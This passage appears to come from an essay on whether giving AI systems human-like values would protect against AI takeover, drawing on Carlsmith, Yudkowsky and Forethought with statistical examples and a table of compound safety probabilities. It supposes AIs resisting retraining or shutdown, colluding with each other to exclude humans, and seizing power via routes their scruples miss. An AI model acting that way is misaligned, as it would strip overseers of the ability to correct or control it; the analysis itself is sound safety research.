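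Suppose niceness follows a bell curve among both people and AIs. In this example, people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only agents below −1 try to take over, the people who try will average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. So even if AIs were nicer on average, those that tried to take over could be much worse than their human counterparts. Making AIs more human-like could help by removing the worst possibilities, even if many of the remaining systems would still abuse power.

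### Human values taken to extremes

Another worry applies even to people with good intentions. A familiar argument says that if a powerful enough AI pursues a slightly wrong goal, the resulting world will be worthless. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to other people's goals too.

Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. Both favor curing painful diseases, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it to be empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with one another about which kind of pleasure to produce. Selfish goals differ more obviously, since each person wants good things for themselves.

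Carlsmith calls the idea that people would come to agree if they thought for longer a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky has argued that reality corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct its values in the same way. If so, reality doesn't correct human values either, and people who start with slightly different values could end up far apart.

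Forethought makes a similar point with two people who start walking from the same place in directions that differ by five degrees. After ten metres they are less than a metre apart, but after a hundred miles they are almost nine miles apart. People may agree today partly because they haven't pursued their ideals very far. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ideals can all support them. People also face pressure to conform. For example, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, and the Church gave it up.

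How much disagreement matters depends on how the goals differ. Suppose two people score every option, their scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If one person picks their favourite of 100 options, it will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average by their own scoring and about 2.3 by the other person's. With a billion options, the figures are about 6.1 and 5.5. The other person's gain over an average option is 90% of the chooser's, however many options there are.

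So a powerful search makes a small difference disastrous only if the correlation also breaks down among the extreme options, as it does between bliss and an empty universe. Carlsmith accepts that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens.

Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better with unlimited power than a paperclip maximiser would, and would be less likely to kill everyone. But he still finds it frightening to make any person or AI an all-powerful dictator. We live together peacefully partly because of checks and balances, so we don't have to find out what each of us would do without them.

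A commenter on the essay objects that if adding powerful agents with different values always made us worse off, population growth would be bad for us too. Yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Each of us would have a larger share of the power, but there would be less trade and fewer inventions.

One discussion of the essay opens with a comment titled *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. Another participant replies that population growth works out well because people genuinely care about each other. In this participant's view, perhaps 1% of people cooperate only when it benefits them, they already do a lot of damage, and the results would be terrible if 90% were like that. The first commenter answers that even selfish people have good reasons to keep their promises and obey the law. For example, a baker who cares about nobody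 still sells bread, and a fraudster risks losing future customers.

Both explanations have some merit, but the commercial one depends on the baker needing customers. Like Railton's hope that AIs would value us as partners, it fails once we have nothing to offer and no way to punish cheating. Carlsmith adds that even if there were many AIs, they might make agreements with each other and leave us out.

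Forethought also sees bargaining as the most likely route to an excellent future. Under the right conditions, people with different ideals could each get most of what they want by dividing resources or trading. This is a good answer to the worry about extreme values as long as power remains divided.

An AI with human values that took permanent control would have disempowered humanity, whether the future it then built was good or terrible. Evidence about how people handle power is therefore more relevant to the catastrophic-risk argument than the dispute over ideal futures or the differences between kinds of utilitarian.

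### What would be reassuring

A link between competence and goals would keep us safe only if it favoured human-friendly goals, not merely human-like ones. It would also have to hold for nearly every system built, including those far more capable than humans, and survive deliberate attempts to break it.

It is easy to underestimate how reliable the link would need to be. If each system is safe with probability s, and the n systems are independent, then

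P(all safe) = sⁿ.

With 100 systems that are each 99% likely to be safe, the result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives some other cases.

| Chance that each system is safe | 10 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real systems would probably not be independent. Companies train their models on much of the same text using similar methods, and they run many copies of each model. If the 100 systems were copies of one model with the same goals, they would all be safe or all be unsafe, and the chance that all were safe would be 99%. If developers discovered that one system was dangerous, they could also check the others and change how they trained the next one.

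Independent failures aren't necessarily worse, even though at least one failure is more likely. On average, one of the 100 independent systems would be unsafe, and the other 99 could help to deal with it. If all the systems failed together, no safe ones would be left to help. Carlsmith similarly suggests that if a few copies of an AI misbehaved on unusual inputs, people could use the other copies to deal with the problem.

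Suppose the safe systems stop each dangerous one 95% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100 independent systems is dangerous and isn't stopped is then about 5%, which is worse than the 1% chance that 100 identical systems all turn out to be dangerous. If the safe systems succeed 99.9% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and independent systems are safer than identical ones. The calculation assumes that a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it.

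The link would also have to withstand people who tried to break it. Ideally, training a system to be harmful would also make it incompetent. Today's models have no protection that strong, since a few thousand examples were enough to turn some helpful models malicious, mostly with only a small loss of ability.

A system that stayed friendly by fighting all attempts to retrain it would also fight developers who were trying to correct its mistakes, so its friendliness would be much less reassuring. Carlsmith observes that people generally resist both death and brainwashing. For the same reasons, an AI with ordinary human motives might resist being switched off or retrained.

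Finally, everything we know about human decency comes from beings of roughly human ability. Even if human-like goals led to decent behavior in every system up to that level, they might not in one that could overpower everyone, and we couldn't safely build one to find out.

Carlsmith hopes to avoid depending on an AI's long-term goals by giving it something more like scruples. An honest person refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later. In the same way, an AI could refuse to seize power because it objects to the action itself, without calculating whether seizing power would lead to a better world.

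Giving AI systems scruples seems a better aim than copying human nature as a whole, but it becomes harder as systems grow more capable and find more ways around those scruples. An AI that can find a thousand ways to take over could still do so if its scruples ruled out 999 of them.
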